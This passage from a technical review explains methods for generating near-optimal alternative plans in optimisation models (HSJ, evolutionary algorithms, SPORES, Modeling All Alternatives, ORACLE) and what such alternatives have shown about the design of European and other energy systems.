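Hopkins and colleagues adapted the idea to dynamic programming, which solves a problem in stages and stores the best way to reach each intermediate point. Finding the shortest route through a road network is a typical example. Limiting total cost complicates this method because the computer must also track the cost so far of each partial route. Hopkins and colleagues instead penalized every decision that an earlier plan had used.

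In their small example, the most expensive road link costs 5, so they added 5 to every link on the cheapest route and solved the problem again. The second route cost 8 and reused no links. They penalized its links too, and the third route cost 11 and again reused none. The fourth cost 8 but reused two links, so its total with penalties was 18. This total cannot fall from one round to the next, so later routes must be more expensive, more similar to earlier ones, or both. An analyst can stop once the total is too high to be interesting.

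Hopkins and colleagues then applied the method to the Hickory Creek watershed in Will County, Illinois. The model assigned uses such as farming, recreation and housing of various densities to parts of the watershed to maximize economic rent (the return that land yields after costs) minus flood damage. Their first penalties were too high. The first alternative changed all but two of the land-use decisions and lowered the rent by 11%, and the second lowered it by 41%. After they cut the penalties to a tenth, they obtained five alternatives within 10% of the best rent. The method requires this trial and error because a penalty doesn't set the slack directly.

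The five plans had nearly the same economic rent but differed in peak flow at the bottom of the watershed, which was not part of the model's objective. The peak was about 20,000 cubic feet per second in the original plan and ranged from 18,000 to 30,000 in the alternatives. The plans could therefore have very different consequences for a town downstream.

Counting changes was less informative. The fifth alternative had 20 new land uses on the floodplain, but 17 of them only added or removed basins that hold back stormwater, leaving 3 truly new uses. Whether the other 17 count as differences depends on what people want to know, since someone worried about the character of a neighborhood might not notice basins that would be important to someone worried about flooding.

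### Evolutionary algorithms for nonlinear problems

HSJ and the other early methods all rely on a solver that can find an exact optimum, which limits the formulas they can use. In the sewage problem, the cost per unit of treatment falls as a plant gets larger, so a graph of cost against capacity is a curve. Chang and colleagues had to replace each curve with a fixed charge for building the plant and a constant cost per unit. In other problems, the analyst can't write a usable formula at all, for instance when predicting a river's pollution requires a simulation.

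An evolutionary algorithm needs only a way to score plans, such as a simulation. It starts with a population of plans, makes small random changes to some (mutation), combines parts of others (recombination), and keeps the best-scoring plans. It repeats these steps many times. Falkenhausen applied such a method to regional waste treatment in 1979. According to Chang and colleagues, he found more solutions than with branch and bound, but they tended to be similar, and he noted that the first feasible plans might be hard to find.

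In the town example, combining two feasible plans can produce infeasible ones. Suppose the population includes (100, 0) and (40, 60), which are both within a slack of 10%. Taking x from the second plan and y from the first gives (40, 0), which leaves the town short of power. Taking x from the first and y from the second gives (100, 60), which costs 1,660, more than the slack allows. An algorithm can reject such plans, repair them or give them a worse score.

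If an evolutionary algorithm scores plans only on cost, selection gradually fills the population with slight variations on the cheapest plan found so far. Later evolutionary methods for MGA changed what the algorithm rewards. One approach divides the population into groups. The first group searches for the lowest cost, and each of the others searches for plans within the cost limit that are as far as possible from the other groups' plans. In the town's case, the first group would move toward (100, 0), a second toward (0, 100), and a third might settle near (50, 50), which HSJ misses at 10% slack.

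Because the groups develop at the same time, the result depends less on which plan came first. The analyst still has to choose a measure of distance, and is less certain about cost, because the slack is a percentage of the least cost and evolutionary algorithms don't prove that they have found it. If the cheapest plan the algorithm found for the town cost 1,020 instead of 1,000, a slack of 10% would set the limit at 1,122 instead of 1,100, and some of the alternatives could cost more than the town had meant to allow. The algorithm may also have to score thousands of plans, which is slow if each score requires a long simulation. There is much less reason to accept these drawbacks for linear models, because a solver can find the true minimum.

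## How do current methods map the whole near-optimal set?

HSJ often stops after two or three plans, and its results don't show how many very different plans it missed. Later methods for linear models keep the cost limit but run the solver dozens or hundreds of times. The newest methods also measure how much of the near-optimal set is still unexplored.

### One problem with many sets of weights

Most current methods solve the same problem repeatedly. The analyst picks the totals to explore, such as the capacity of each technology, and gives each total a weight. If z is the list of totals and w the list of weights, each run is:

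minimize w·z

subject to the original constraints and cost ≤ (1 + ε)ν*.

The expression w·z multiplies each total by its weight and adds up the results. A positive weight makes the solver reduce that total, and a negative weight makes it increase the total. Turan and colleagues point out that most MGA algorithms differ only in how they set the weights.

In the town example with a slack of 10%, a weight of 1 on x and 0 on y minimizes the power bought from source X, which gives (0, 100). Weights of −1 on both maximize the total power bought within the budget, which gives (100, 9.1).

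Each run ends on the boundary of the near-optimal set, usually at a corner, which is a problem for anyone who wants a compromise. For example, the plan (50, 50) lies on the edge between (100, 0) and (0, 100). It is optimal only if x and y have the same positive weight, but then every other plan on that edge is optimal too, so no weights single out (50, 50). Good weights help an analyst find the corners, but finding the plans between them requires a separate step.

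### Minimum, maximum and random directions

The most systematic choice is to minimize and maximize each total. With n totals, this takes at most 2n runs and gives each total's exact range. The runs are independent, so an analyst can do them all at the same time.

Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives* that people may think they can combine any values from the ranges. In the town, both x and y range from 0 to 100, but (0, 0) supplies no power and (100, 100) is far over the budget.

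Another method draws each weight at random between −1 and 1. With many totals, two random directions are usually almost at right angles, so the first few runs explore quite different parts of the set. Given unlimited runs, this method finds every corner, but some corners take much longer to find than others. If every direction is equally likely in the town's case, a run has about a 49% chance of ending at the sharp corner (0, 100) and a 13% chance of ending at the blunt corner (100, 9.1). Ten runs would miss the blunt corner about 24% of the time. A version that uses only the weights −1, 0 and 1 may miss some corners even with unlimited runs.

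### SPORES and the location of plants

National totals hide the question of where to build. SPORES, a method by Francesco Lombardi and others, gives a separate weight to each technology in each place. It works as follows:

1. Find the cheapest plan.
2. For each technology in each place, divide the capacity built by the most that could be built there, and add the result to its weight.
3. Minimize the weighted sum of all these capacities within the cost limit.
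4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a number of plans chosen in advance.

Suppose two regions could each hold 10 GW of wind power, and the cheapest plan puts 8 GW in the first and 1 GW in the second. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.1, which pushes the next plan's wind power toward the second region. If that plan puts 2 GW in the first and 7 GW in the second, the weights become 1.0 and 0.8. Most of the wind power has moved to the second region, but the total is still 9 GW.

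There are so many locations to vary that every run could produce the same mix of technologies in different places. SPORES therefore also runs separate batches that push the total capacity of one technology up or down while varying the locations.

Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger (2022), in *What is redundant and what is not?*, tested four rules for setting the weights on a model of the European power system with 97 places. The first was the rule above, the second added a fixed amount to the weight of anything an earlier plan had used, and the third added random amounts. The fourth set each weight by how far the latest capacity was from its average in earlier plans. Each test produced 210 plans at a slack of 10%, with 50 from the main search and 160 from batches that pushed a technology up or down.

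The random and average-based rules produced a wider range of technology mixes. The other two produced many plans with similar totals, but more of their plans spread out onshore wind farms. Lombardi and colleagues counted the plans in which the region with the most onshore wind had a share at least 20% smaller than in the cheapest plan, and the original SPORES rule produced the most.

They then looked for plans that met this condition and used no bioenergy. The fixed-amount and average-based rules found none, so someone who relied on either would have concluded that avoiding bioenergy requires large concentrations of wind farms. The original and random rules found such plans, although the random rule's plan had about three times as much onshore wind. When the researchers gave less weight to pushing technologies up or down, none of the four rules found such a plan.

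This is good evidence that a plan can be possible even if it doesn't appear among 210 alternatives. It is weaker evidence about which rule to use, because the results depend on the two conditions the researchers picked. Lombardi and colleagues suggest using the average-based rule for the main search and the original rule for the other batches, then searching again once people have said what they want to see more of. If someone already knows what to ask for, the analyst can add it as a constraint and check directly whether such a plan exists.

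### Modeling All Alternatives

Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems*, tried to find the entire near-optimal set. Their method, Modeling All Alternatives, uses the convex hull of the plans found so far, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. In a linear model, every plan inside the hull is also near-optimal. The first phase finds the hull:

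1. Find the cheapest plan, then minimize and maximize each total.
2. Compute the convex hull of all the plans found.
3. Search straight outward from each face of the hull. The weights come from the direction perpendicular to the face.
4. Add any new plans and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the volume of the hull has almost stopped growing.

Suppose step 1 finds only (100, 0) and (0, 100) in the town example. The hull is the line between them. Searching outward from that line finds (100, 9.1), which expands the hull to the full triangle. Searches from the triangle's sides find no new points. The near-optimal set of a linear model has a finite number of corners, so the method would find all of them if it ran long enough.

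The second phase picks plans evenly from inside the hull. The computer divides the hull into simplexes (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and draws from each in proportion to its volume. To draw from a triangle, it takes two random numbers between 0 and 1, say 0.2 and 0.7, which split the interval into lengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. It uses these lengths to weight the triangle's corners. In the town's triangle, this gives 0.2 × (100, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 100) + 0.3 × (100, 9.1), or about (50, 52.7), at a cost of 1,080.

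Pedersen and colleagues applied the method to electricity in 30 European countries, with a 95% cut in CO₂ emissions and a slack of 10%. The first phase required solving the model 244 times, compared with 12 times to minimize and maximize each technology. Each run took up to 15 minutes, so running them one after another would take up to 61 hours, compared with up to 3 hours for the 12 runs. The computer then drew 500,000 mixed plans at more than 100,000 a minute.

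The hull becomes harder to compute as the number of totals grows. Even with 64 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, Pedersen and colleagues could not compute it for more than 10 totals. With eight totals, the computing time can grow with the fourth power of the number of plans, so twice as many plans could take 16 times as long.

The stopping rule is also unreliable. The hull may grow slowly because the search has covered nearly all of the near-optimal set, or because it is sampling in the wrong places. When Turan and colleagues compared several methods, most of the hulls had nearly stopped growing after about 50 runs, although some were much smaller than others.

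Pedersen and colleagues interpret the density of the sampled plans as a sign of how robust a choice is, and even how likely it is, because more configurations lead to the dense regions. Lau and colleagues argue that frequency has no practical meaning. The town example supports them. If a computer draws plans evenly from the triangle, the town buys more than 70.7 units from X in half of them. This happens only because the budget leaves more room for spare power when most of the power comes from the cheaper source, and it doesn't make the town any more likely to choose X.

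### Mixing the plans already found

Lau and colleagues make it possible to explore the hull without computing its faces. Their method starts with plans from any MGA algorithm and keeps only the capacities and a few results, such as cost and emissions. A new plan is a mix of these:

z = λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂ + … + λₘzₘ

where the shares λ are zero or more and add up to 1. For example, half of (100, 0) and half of (0, 100) make (50, 50). A user can set the shares directly, or add a condition or a new objective and let a solver find them. This is a small linear program, so it works with many more totals than Modeling All Alternatives.

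Lau and colleagues tested the method on a three-zone model of New England, using 200 random-direction plans and the cheapest plan. Mixing these into 50 new plans took 0.03 seconds on a laptop, while the full model took about 600 seconds for each plan. Generating 200 alternatives with gas plants limited to 15,000 MW took 2.17 seconds. People at a planning meeting could request a change and see the result within seconds.

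Mixing gives exact values for anything proportional to capacity, such as the land that solar farms occupy. It only estimates results that depend on how the system runs. If two plans operate their batteries differently, a mix of the two schedules is possible but probably not the cheapest way to run the mixed system. Lau and colleagues put the 50 plans back into the full model and found that mixing had overestimated total cost by 3% on average and by up to 7%. Emissions estimates were usually within 10% of the full model's values, but several errors were larger. Analysts should therefore run the full model for any plan under serious consideration.

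The method can also produce plans for a smaller slack. Mixing 60% of a plan that costs 10% extra with 40% of the cheapest plan gives one that costs at most 6% extra. Lau and colleagues describe this as effectively a new MGA run at the lower budget, but the full set of plans within that budget can be much larger than the set this produces. Suppose source Y in the town can supply only 50 units. At a slack of 10%, the town can buy at most 50 units from Y. Mixing these plans equally with the cheapest one gives plans for a slack of 5%, but they buy at most 25 units from Y, even though (50, 50) costs exactly 5% extra.

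### ORACLE: closing in from both sides

A hull of found plans doesn't show how much lies outside it. Turan and colleagues solve this problem in ORACLE by keeping two shapes. The inner shape is the hull of the plans found so far, and the outer shape is a region known to contain every near-optimal plan. The true set lies between them. ORACLE works as follows:

1. Start with the cheapest plan as the inner shape and known limits on each total as the outer shape.
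2. Find the point in the outer shape that is furthest from the inner shape. Call this distance d.
3. If d is within the chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, use the full model to find the near-optimal plan closest to that point.
5. Add the plan to the inner shape. If the point itself was not near-optimal, cut it off the outer shape, and go back to step 2.

Distance here means the largest difference in any single total. Suppose the analyst in the town already knows (100, 0) and (0, 100), and starts with an outer shape in which x and y can each be anything from 0 to 100:

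| Round | Furthest point in outer shape | Distance d | Closest near-optimal plan | Removed from outer shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100, 100) | 50 | (52.4, 52.4) | everything that costs over 1,100 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 50 | (50, 50) | everything that supplies under 100 |
| 3 | (100, 9.1) | 4.3 | (100, 9.1) | nothing |
| 4 | none | 0 | none | nothing |

With a tolerance of 5 units, the search could have stopped in the third round, because every near-optimal plan was already within 4.3 units of a mix of known plans. Each cut removes part of the outer shape, so ORACLE always reaches the tolerance after a finite number of rounds.

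Step 2 is the difficult one because finding the furthest point requires solving a mixed-integer program that grows with every plan found. In a test on Switzerland's energy system, after about 100 rounds this step took longer than solving the energy model, although the whole search still finished in under four and a half hours.

G-ORACLE, by Hajikazemi and Steinke, removes this difficulty. Along a straight line segment, the distance to a convex shape is never greater than it is at the farther end, so the point of the outer shape furthest from the inner shape can always be found at a corner. G-ORACLE keeps a list of the corners, computes the distance from each one to the inner shape, and picks the largest. It also quickly checks whether a newly found plan could have changed an old distance. For corners that remained after a cut, this check made 98.7% of the recalculations unnecessary.

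Hajikazemi and Steinke tested both versions on a European electricity model with 2.72 million variables, exploring eight totals at a slack of 5%. ORACLE's method took more than 8 hours to find the furthest point in round 94 alone. G-ORACLE never took more than 7 seconds for this step and finished in 247 rounds. Each round still required solving the full model twice, which typically took about six and a half minutes in total, or roughly 27 hours over the whole search.

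The tolerance was 4% of each total's range. The capacity of ordinary fixed solar panels could be anywhere from 184 to 1,290 GW, so their tolerance was about 44 GW, and even this map is fairly coarse. Adding more totals would also make the search harder, because the number of corners can grow very quickly. The outer shape ended with about 139,000 corners, far fewer than the theoretical maximum of 2.7 billion, but Hajikazemi and Steinke did not test more than eight totals.

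### How do the methods compare?

*Measuring exploration* (Lau, Patankar and Jenkins, 2024) compared four existing methods on models that plan new energy capacity. Turan and colleagues report that it found HSJ explored the near-optimal set poorly. Because volumes are hard to compute in many dimensions, the paper also suggested adding up the areas covered by each pair of totals instead. But Turan and colleagues point out that this sum doesn't always increase when the volume does.

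Turan and colleagues compared the methods on a model of Switzerland in 2050, allowing each method up to 200 runs. They set the slack to 10% and explored the capacities of solar, wind, nuclear, coal with carbon capture, and gas with and without carbon capture. They then built an inner and an outer shape from each method's results and measured the distance between the two.

ORACLE reached a distance of 1 GW in 30 rounds and 0.1 GW in 144. Searching in random directions reduced the distance from 40 GW to about 4.5 GW, whether or not minimum and maximum searches came first. SPORES improved quickly and then stopped improving, while HSJ hardly improved.

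These numbers make the older methods look worse than they were. A method can find nearly the whole near-optimal set, and so have a good inner shape, while its outer shape is too poor to confirm this. In an appendix, Turan and colleagues compared every method's inner shape with ORACLE's final outer shape. Random directions and the minimum and maximum searches came within about 0.8 GW of the true set, and random weights of −1, 0 and 1 came within about 2 GW.

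This also changes how to interpret one of their examples. They found a near-optimal design with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas, while the closest design from the minimum and maximum searches had a lot of wind and no solar. The moderate design was missing mainly because nobody had mixed the designs from those searches. Mixing them would have produced it to within about 0.8 GW for each technology, but someone who looked only at the list of designs could conclude that it was impossible.

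The test also put SPORES at a disadvantage because the model treats Switzerland as a single place, which left SPORES no locations to vary. SPORES was designed to spread wind farms across 97 regions, so it can't show its main advantage on six national totals, even though Turan and colleagues consulted its developers.

| Method | When it stops | What it guarantees | Number of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
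| Minimum and maximum | after at most two runs per total | exact range of each total | no practical limit from the method |
| Random directions | when the analyst decides | every corner, with unlimited runs | no practical limit from the method |
| SPORES | after a chosen number of plans | none of its own | can treat each technology in each place separately |
| Modeling All Alternatives | when the hull's volume stops growing | the whole set, if it runs to the end | up to about 8 to 10 |
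| ORACLE | when d is within the tolerance | every plan within d of the hull | 6 tested |
| G-ORACLE | when d is within the tolerance | every plan within d of the hull | 8 tested |

Speed still matters when choosing a method. Turan and colleagues mention a European model that takes about four hours to solve. Each round depends on the one before, so 144 rounds with one solution each would take 24 days. An analyst could instead run 144 random directions on many computers at once, then calculate d to see how good the result was. Turan and colleagues recommend measuring d whichever method an analyst uses.

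### What coverage guarantees about an omitted goal

Coverage matters because people may care about something the model leaves out. Suppose every near-optimal plan lies within distance d of the hull of the found plans, and the omitted goal is linear, with score w·z for some unstated weights w. Then the best of the found plans falls short of the best near-optimal plan on that goal by at most ‖w‖d. If distance is measured as the largest difference in any single total, ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

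The proof takes two steps. Let z be the best near-optimal plan for this goal and y the closest point to it in the hull:

1. w·z − w·y = w·(z − y) ≤ ‖w‖d, because no total differs by more than d.
2. The point y is a mix of found plans, so its score is an average of their scores, and at least one of them scores as well as y or better.

Suppose the Swiss model leaves out the land that wind and solar power occupy. Pedersen and colleagues assume that one square kilometer holds 20 MW of onshore wind or 145 MW of solar, so 1 GW needs about 50 km² for wind and 6.9 km² for solar. If the other technologies need no land, the weights add up to 56.9 km² per GW. At ORACLE's distance of 0.1 GW, at least one of the plans found uses at most 5.7 km² more land than the near-optimal plan that uses the least. At a distance of 4.5 GW, that limit rises to 256 km².

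Nobody had to mention land use before the search for this guarantee to hold. But it has three important limits.

A map of the near-optimal set can offer guarantees for an objective the model leaves out only if that objective depends on the totals the analyst explored. For example, even a perfect map of national totals does not guarantee a good option for people who care which valley gets the wind farms.

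The guarantee also applies only to the full set of plans found. If an analyst finds 150 plans but shows people three, d has to be the distance to the hull of those three, which is usually much larger.

Finally, the second step of the proof does not hold for many nonlinear goals. Suppose the town wants to keep as much power as possible if either source fails, so a plan's score is the smaller of x and y. At a slack of 10%, the best plan is about (52.4, 52.4), with a score of 52.4. The three corners of the near-optimal set score 0, 0 and 9.1. An analyst who has found all three corners has covered the whole set (d = 0), but the best of those three plans still scores 43.3 below the best plan in the set.

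Mixing can fix this. If people can explore the whole hull instead of only the found plans, they need only the first step, which works for any goal that changes gradually. If changing every total by at most 1 unit changes the score by at most L, some mix falls short by at most Ld. This bound fails for a goal with a sudden jump, like the emissions grant in the earlier council example, because the closest mix might just miss the threshold.

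### Yes-or-no decisions

Hulls and mixing fail in a mixed-integer program, because combining half of one plan with half of another may mean building two half plants. Pedersen and colleagues therefore consider Modeling All Alternatives unsuitable for such problems.

Changing the weights still finds some discrete plans, but it can miss others. Suppose the town needs four equal plants, split in any way between X and Y. A plan with two at each site is halfway between four at X and four at Y, so weights on the totals can't single it out. In the linear model, the analyst could get it by mixing those two plans. When plants must be whole, a mix may give a fractional number of them, and the computer has to check whether each whole-number plan works.

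One alternative is to exclude each plan after finding it. Give each possible plant a variable b that is 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not. If the first plan builds plants A and B but not C and D, the number of decisions that differ from it is:

(1 − b_A) + (1 − b_B) + b_C + b_D

Requiring a new plan to differ from the first in at least one decision rules out only the first plan. Requiring at least two differences also rules out plans that change a single decision. The analyst adds such a constraint for each plan found and solves the model again until no plan remains within the cost limit. If each new plan must differ from all earlier ones in at least k decisions, then when the search ends, every near-optimal combination of decisions differs from some plan on the list in at most k − 1.

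This provides a form of coverage without mixing. If an omitted goal depends only on those yes-or-no decisions, and changing one decision never changes the goal's score by more than L, the best listed plan falls short of the best near-optimal plan by at most (k − 1)L, even if the goal is nonlinear. But forty yes-or-no decisions allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, so listing every near-optimal one may be impossible, and a large k leaves wide gaps between the listed plans.

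Analysts can also let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values and map the resulting linear problem. Its near-optimal set contains every real near-optimal plan, provided the cost limit is based on the cheapest real plan. It also contains impossible plans, so the analyst has to look for whole-number plans inside it and check each one in the original model. Hajikazemi and Steinke credit Schricker and colleagues with extending MGA to energy models with discrete design decisions. Turan and colleagues report that the same researchers proposed measuring the hull's volume as a share of an outer shape's volume, which is a better test of convergence than the hull's growth alone.

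When a model has both yes-or-no and continuous decisions, fixing the yes-or-no choices leaves a linear problem. An analyst can then map the near-optimal capacities and operation separately for each combination of those choices. Mixing two plans from the same map gives another near-optimal plan, but mixing plans from different maps does not. Mapping every combination is practical for a choice between three possible nuclear plants, but not when a planner must decide whether to build each of hundreds of power lines.

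## What have near-optimal alternatives shown about energy systems?

Energy modelers began using MGA almost thirty years after the Illinois group tried it on land use and sewage plants. DeCarolis (2011), in *Using modeling to generate alternatives (MGA) to expand our thinking*, introduced it in response to the common practice of dealing with uncertainty by building larger, more complex models and then running a few detailed scenarios. According to the survey by Neumann and Brown, his example treated U.S. electricity as one region at one moment, required an 85% cut in emissions, and produced nine plans with a slack of up to 25%. The model did not distinguish a sunny noon from a still winter night, so it could illustrate the method but not test the plans.

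### The first plans from a working energy model

*Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* (DeCarolis, Babaee and colleagues, 2019; first published in 2016) uses Temoa, an open-source model. The model covers U.S. electricity and part of the car fleet from 2015 to 2050, with 34 electricity technologies and 48 types of car. It represents each year with four times of day and no seasons.

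With no climate policy, the cheapest system kept its coal plants and had no plug-in cars. A cap that cut CO₂ emissions by 40% by 2050 added only 0.4% to the total cost. The researchers kept this cap and ran a version of HSJ four times at each of four slacks, which they measured from the cost of the system without a cap. Four of the 16 alternatives show how much the plans varied:

| Plan | Slack | CO₂ cut by 2050 | Electricity | Cars |
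|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest under the cap | none (costs 0.4% extra) | 40% | less coal, more wind, some coal with carbon capture | mostly gasoline |
| Alternative 1 | 1% | 63% | wind, coal with carbon capture, nuclear | mostly gasoline |
| Alternative 2 | 2% | 41% | coal with carbon capture, nuclear, gas, renewables | some electric |
| Alternative 3 | 5% | 84% | gas, biomass, wind | many electric |
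| Alternative 4 | 10% | 40% | nearly 60% gas | diesel, plug-in hybrid and electric |

The first alternative costs about 0.6% more than the cheapest plan under the cap and cuts emissions by 63% instead of 40%. Emissions don't fall steadily as the slack grows, because the search selects for difference from earlier plans, not for low emissions.

The cleaner plans also depended on how the researchers weighted the technologies. When each earlier use of a technology added 1 to its weight, the plans contained more technologies, but every plan emitted as much as the cap allowed. When the weights reflected each technology's share of supply, emissions in 2050 ranged from 16% to 60% of the 2015 level. DeCarolis and colleagues studied the second group more closely because it included the cleaner plans. They emphasized the method over the specific results because their data were simplified.

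### How different can systems of similar cost be?

Neumann and Brown used a much more detailed model of European electricity, with 100 regions and two-hour time steps over a full year. They minimized and maximized eight totals, such as onshore wind and battery storage, at eight slacks from 0.5% to 10% and three emissions targets, which gave 384 plans. Doing the same for individual countries at three slacks gave the other 1,584 plans.

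The cheapest European system with no emissions costs €246 billion a year. It gets more than half of its electricity from offshore wind, 24% from onshore wind and 16% from solar. If costs may rise by 0.5%, or about €1.2 billion a year, onshore wind capacity can rise or fall by roughly 200 GW and offshore wind by roughly 150 GW. Europe can do without onshore wind if costs may rise by 4%, without offshore wind at 7.5%, and without solar at 10%. Within 10%, the transmission network can nearly double or barely grow, although a system with little new transmission needs more storage and more widely scattered power plants.

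Individual countries have even more freedom. With a 95% cut in emissions and a slack of 5%, any one country can refuse any one generation or storage technology if its neighbors make up for it. But these runs tested only one country's refusal at a time, so they don't show that all countries could refuse whatever they liked simultaneously.

Neumann and Brown warned that the near-optimal set might look very different in a model that covered other sectors as well as electricity. Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2022), in *Diversity of options to eliminate fossil fuels and reach carbon neutrality*, modeled the entire European energy system and still found a wide choice, with 441 feasible carbon-neutral, self-sufficient designs that cost at most 10% more than the cheapest.

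Models differ on whether stricter CO₂ limits leave less choice about what to build. Price and Keppo's *Modelling to generate alternatives* looked for very different paths in a global energy model, and according to Neumann and Brown, the choices it found narrowed as the limits became stricter. In the European model, stricter limits raised the minimum amounts of some technologies but also widened many of the ranges, because the whole system needed more capacity. For example, if the range for a technology moves from 300–600 GW to 500–1,000 GW, planners must build at least 500 GW instead of 300 GW, but the range they can choose from widens from 300 GW to 500 GW.

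A much narrower project also had many designs. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* examines a plan to make hydrogen in Morocco with wind and solar power and deliver 20 TWh of it a year to Belgium. The hydrogen can travel as it is or as ammonia, methane or methanol, by ship or by pipeline, which gives eight pathways. For each one, the researchers found the cheapest design, then used Modeling All Alternatives with a slack of 10% to map five totals: solar, wind, electrolyzers (which split water to make hydrogen), batteries and hydrogen storage.

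If the hydrogen travels by ship without conversion, wind capacity can range from zero to about 10 GW and solar from zero to about 20 GW. The cheapest designs for hydrogen, ammonia and methane have almost no batteries, but some near-optimal designs have up to 60 GWh. Methanol designs can vary less because the methanol plant must run continuously. They need at least 12 GW of solar and 16 GWh of hydrogen storage.

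Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this flatness, where large changes in a plan barely affect its cost, may be common to energy models in general. It could explain why studies of similar systems often recommend quite different plans, because small differences in assumptions would move the optimum a long way. This is still a hypothesis, and a handful of studies can't establish it for all energy systems.

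### Must-haves and must-avoids

When the alternatives vary this much, what they have in common is more interesting. A technology is a must-have if its minimum capacity within the slack is above zero, and a must-avoid if its maximum is zero.

*Policy Decision Support for Renewables Deployment through Spatially Explicit Practically Optimal Alternatives* (Lombardi, Pickering and colleagues, 2020) applied an early version of SPORES to Italy's power system. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the search found 500 near-optimal plans and then selected a few that were far apart. More solar power was essential, while bioenergy could be replaced, but only with difficulty and at high cost. Batteries and international transmission were also among the costliest to replace, according to pv magazine's *Computational method shows Italy may install 144.5 GW of PV by 2050* (2020).

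Knowing how much it costs to do without a technology helps planners more than knowing only whether they can. In the European study, onshore wind, offshore wind and solar are all optional at a slack of 10%. But avoiding onshore wind requires a slack of only 4%, which is useful to know in a country where people object to wind farms near their homes.

Some technologies are optional individually but necessary as a group. Europe can do without either onshore or offshore wind, but not both. Even at a slack of 10%, a system with no emissions needs more than 500 GW of wind power in total, about two-thirds of what the cheapest system has. The Moroccan project can likewise do without either wind or solar for most carriers, but not both, because the model has no other source of power.

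| Study | System | In every near-optimal plan | Missing from at least one plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumann and Brown | European electricity, no emissions, 10% slack | wind of some kind, hydrogen storage, some new transmission | onshore wind, offshore wind, solar, batteries |
| Hajikazemi and Steinke | European electricity, 5% slack | onshore wind, near-shore wind, fixed solar panels, gas plants | floating wind, tracking solar panels, batteries, hydrogen storage |
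| Lombardi and colleagues | Italian electricity | new solar | bioenergy |
| *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* | hydrogen from Morocco to Belgium, 10% slack for each pathway | electrolyzers, and for methanol also solar and hydrogen storage | wind, batteries, and for other carriers also solar and hydrogen storage |

### How must-haves depend on assumptions

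The table's first two rows seem to conflict. Neumann and Brown found that all onshore wind could be removed at a slack of 4%, while Hajikazemi and Steinke, using a model built on the same open software, found that at least 236 GW of it was needed at 5%. Hydrogen storage was essential in the first study but not in the second, probably because the second model always keeps at least 220 GW of gas plants, which can run when there is little wind or sun. Neumann and Brown found that hydrogen storage becomes essential once a system can no longer use gas for this. The difference in onshore wind is harder to explain because the studies differ in several ways, including how finely they divide Europe into regions. Analysts should not present either result to a government simply as what Europe needs.

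Some must-haves follow from how researchers set up the problem. Neumann and Brown kept existing hydropower fixed, so all their plans contain it. Pickering and colleagues looked for self-sufficient systems, so none of their 441 designs depends on energy from outside Europe. The Moroccan project needs electrolyzers because the model includes no other way to make hydrogen. A reader who sees only the list of must-haves could mistake these assumptions for findings.

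Results can also depend on which design the slack is measured from. In the Moroccan study, each pathway can cost up to 10% more than its own cheapest design. Hydrogen by pipeline costs €91 per MWh, while ammonia by ship, the cheapest of the other three carriers, costs €180. If all the pathways had to stay within 10% of the cheapest one, the limit would be about €100, and ammonia, methane and methanol would all be must-avoids. The study's finding that each carrier has many near-optimal designs therefore helps someone who has already chosen a carrier, perhaps to use existing gas pipelines, but it doesn't mean that the four carriers cost about the same.

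Input prices matter in the same way. In the earlier town example with a slack of 10%, source X is optional because the town can buy everything from source Y at 11 per unit. If Y costs 12, the budget of 1,100 allows at most 50 units from Y, and X becomes a must-have. Prices differ far more between energy studies. Neumann and Brown assume that solar panels cost €600 per kW, or 45% as much as onshore wind, while Pedersen and colleagues assume €254 per kW, or 25% as much. A technology that is barely affordable at one set of prices could be hard to avoid at the other. Hajikazemi and Steinke report that Neumann and Brown later addressed this and found some of their near-optimal designs robust to uncertain technology costs.

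Most of these models also use weather from a single year. According to Hajikazemi and Steinke, Grochowicz and others addressed this by finding the near-optimal designs for each of several historical weather years and keeping only those that were near-optimal in every year.

To see how this works in the town example, suppose X is a wind farm whose power costs 10 per unit in an ordinary year and 12 in a calm one, while Y always costs 11. The town needs 100 units, buys no spare power, and allows a slack of 5%. To stay within that slack, it must buy at least 50 units from X in the ordinary year and at most 55 in the calm year, so only plans with 50 to 55 units from X are near-optimal in both. Each year's cheapest plan exceeds the slack in the other year, since buying everything from X costs 9% more than the cheapest plan in the calm year, and buying everything from Y costs 10% more in the ordinary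 year.

Linear cost formulas also make the results less reliable at the edges of the ranges. The Moroccan study uses the same cost per unit of equipment however much the developer buys. Small installations usually cost more per unit, so some designs with a small amount of a technology may be more expensive than estimated.

### How thorough must the search be?

A list of plans can disprove a must-have but can't prove one, because the search may have missed a plan that does without it.

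A technology can also look like one to avoid only because the search missed alternatives that use it. In the Temoa study, solar power appeared in two of the 16 alternatives, both at a slack of 10%, and supplied at most 9% of electricity. When the researchers changed the weights to favor solar power and plug-in cars, solar reached 18% with a slack of only 2%. It would probably have gone higher if the model had not limited how fast solar could grow. Hydrogen cars and concentrating solar plants never appeared in the alternatives, but nobody can conclude that they are too expensive without a similar targeted search.

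Claims about particular places need the same care. Neumann and Brown describe a new power link between northern and southern Germany as a "no-regret" investment of up to 15 GW for a system with no emissions. They noticed it in the plan that adds as little transmission as possible across Europe, but none of their zero-emission runs minimized this link. Another run that did so could show whether a plan can avoid the link, perhaps by building slightly more transmission elsewhere.

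Nobody can run such a test for every possible location and combination. Lombardi and his co-authors (2022) compared search rules and concluded that no realistic amount of computing can reveal the full variety of technologies and locations. But a thorough test is feasible for a few national totals. Eight technologies form 255 possible groups, and minimizing the total capacity of each group would show every case in which at least one member is essential. At 6.5 hours per run, the average for Neumann and Brown's main set, the 255 runs would take 69 days on one computer, but they are independent and could be done in parallel.

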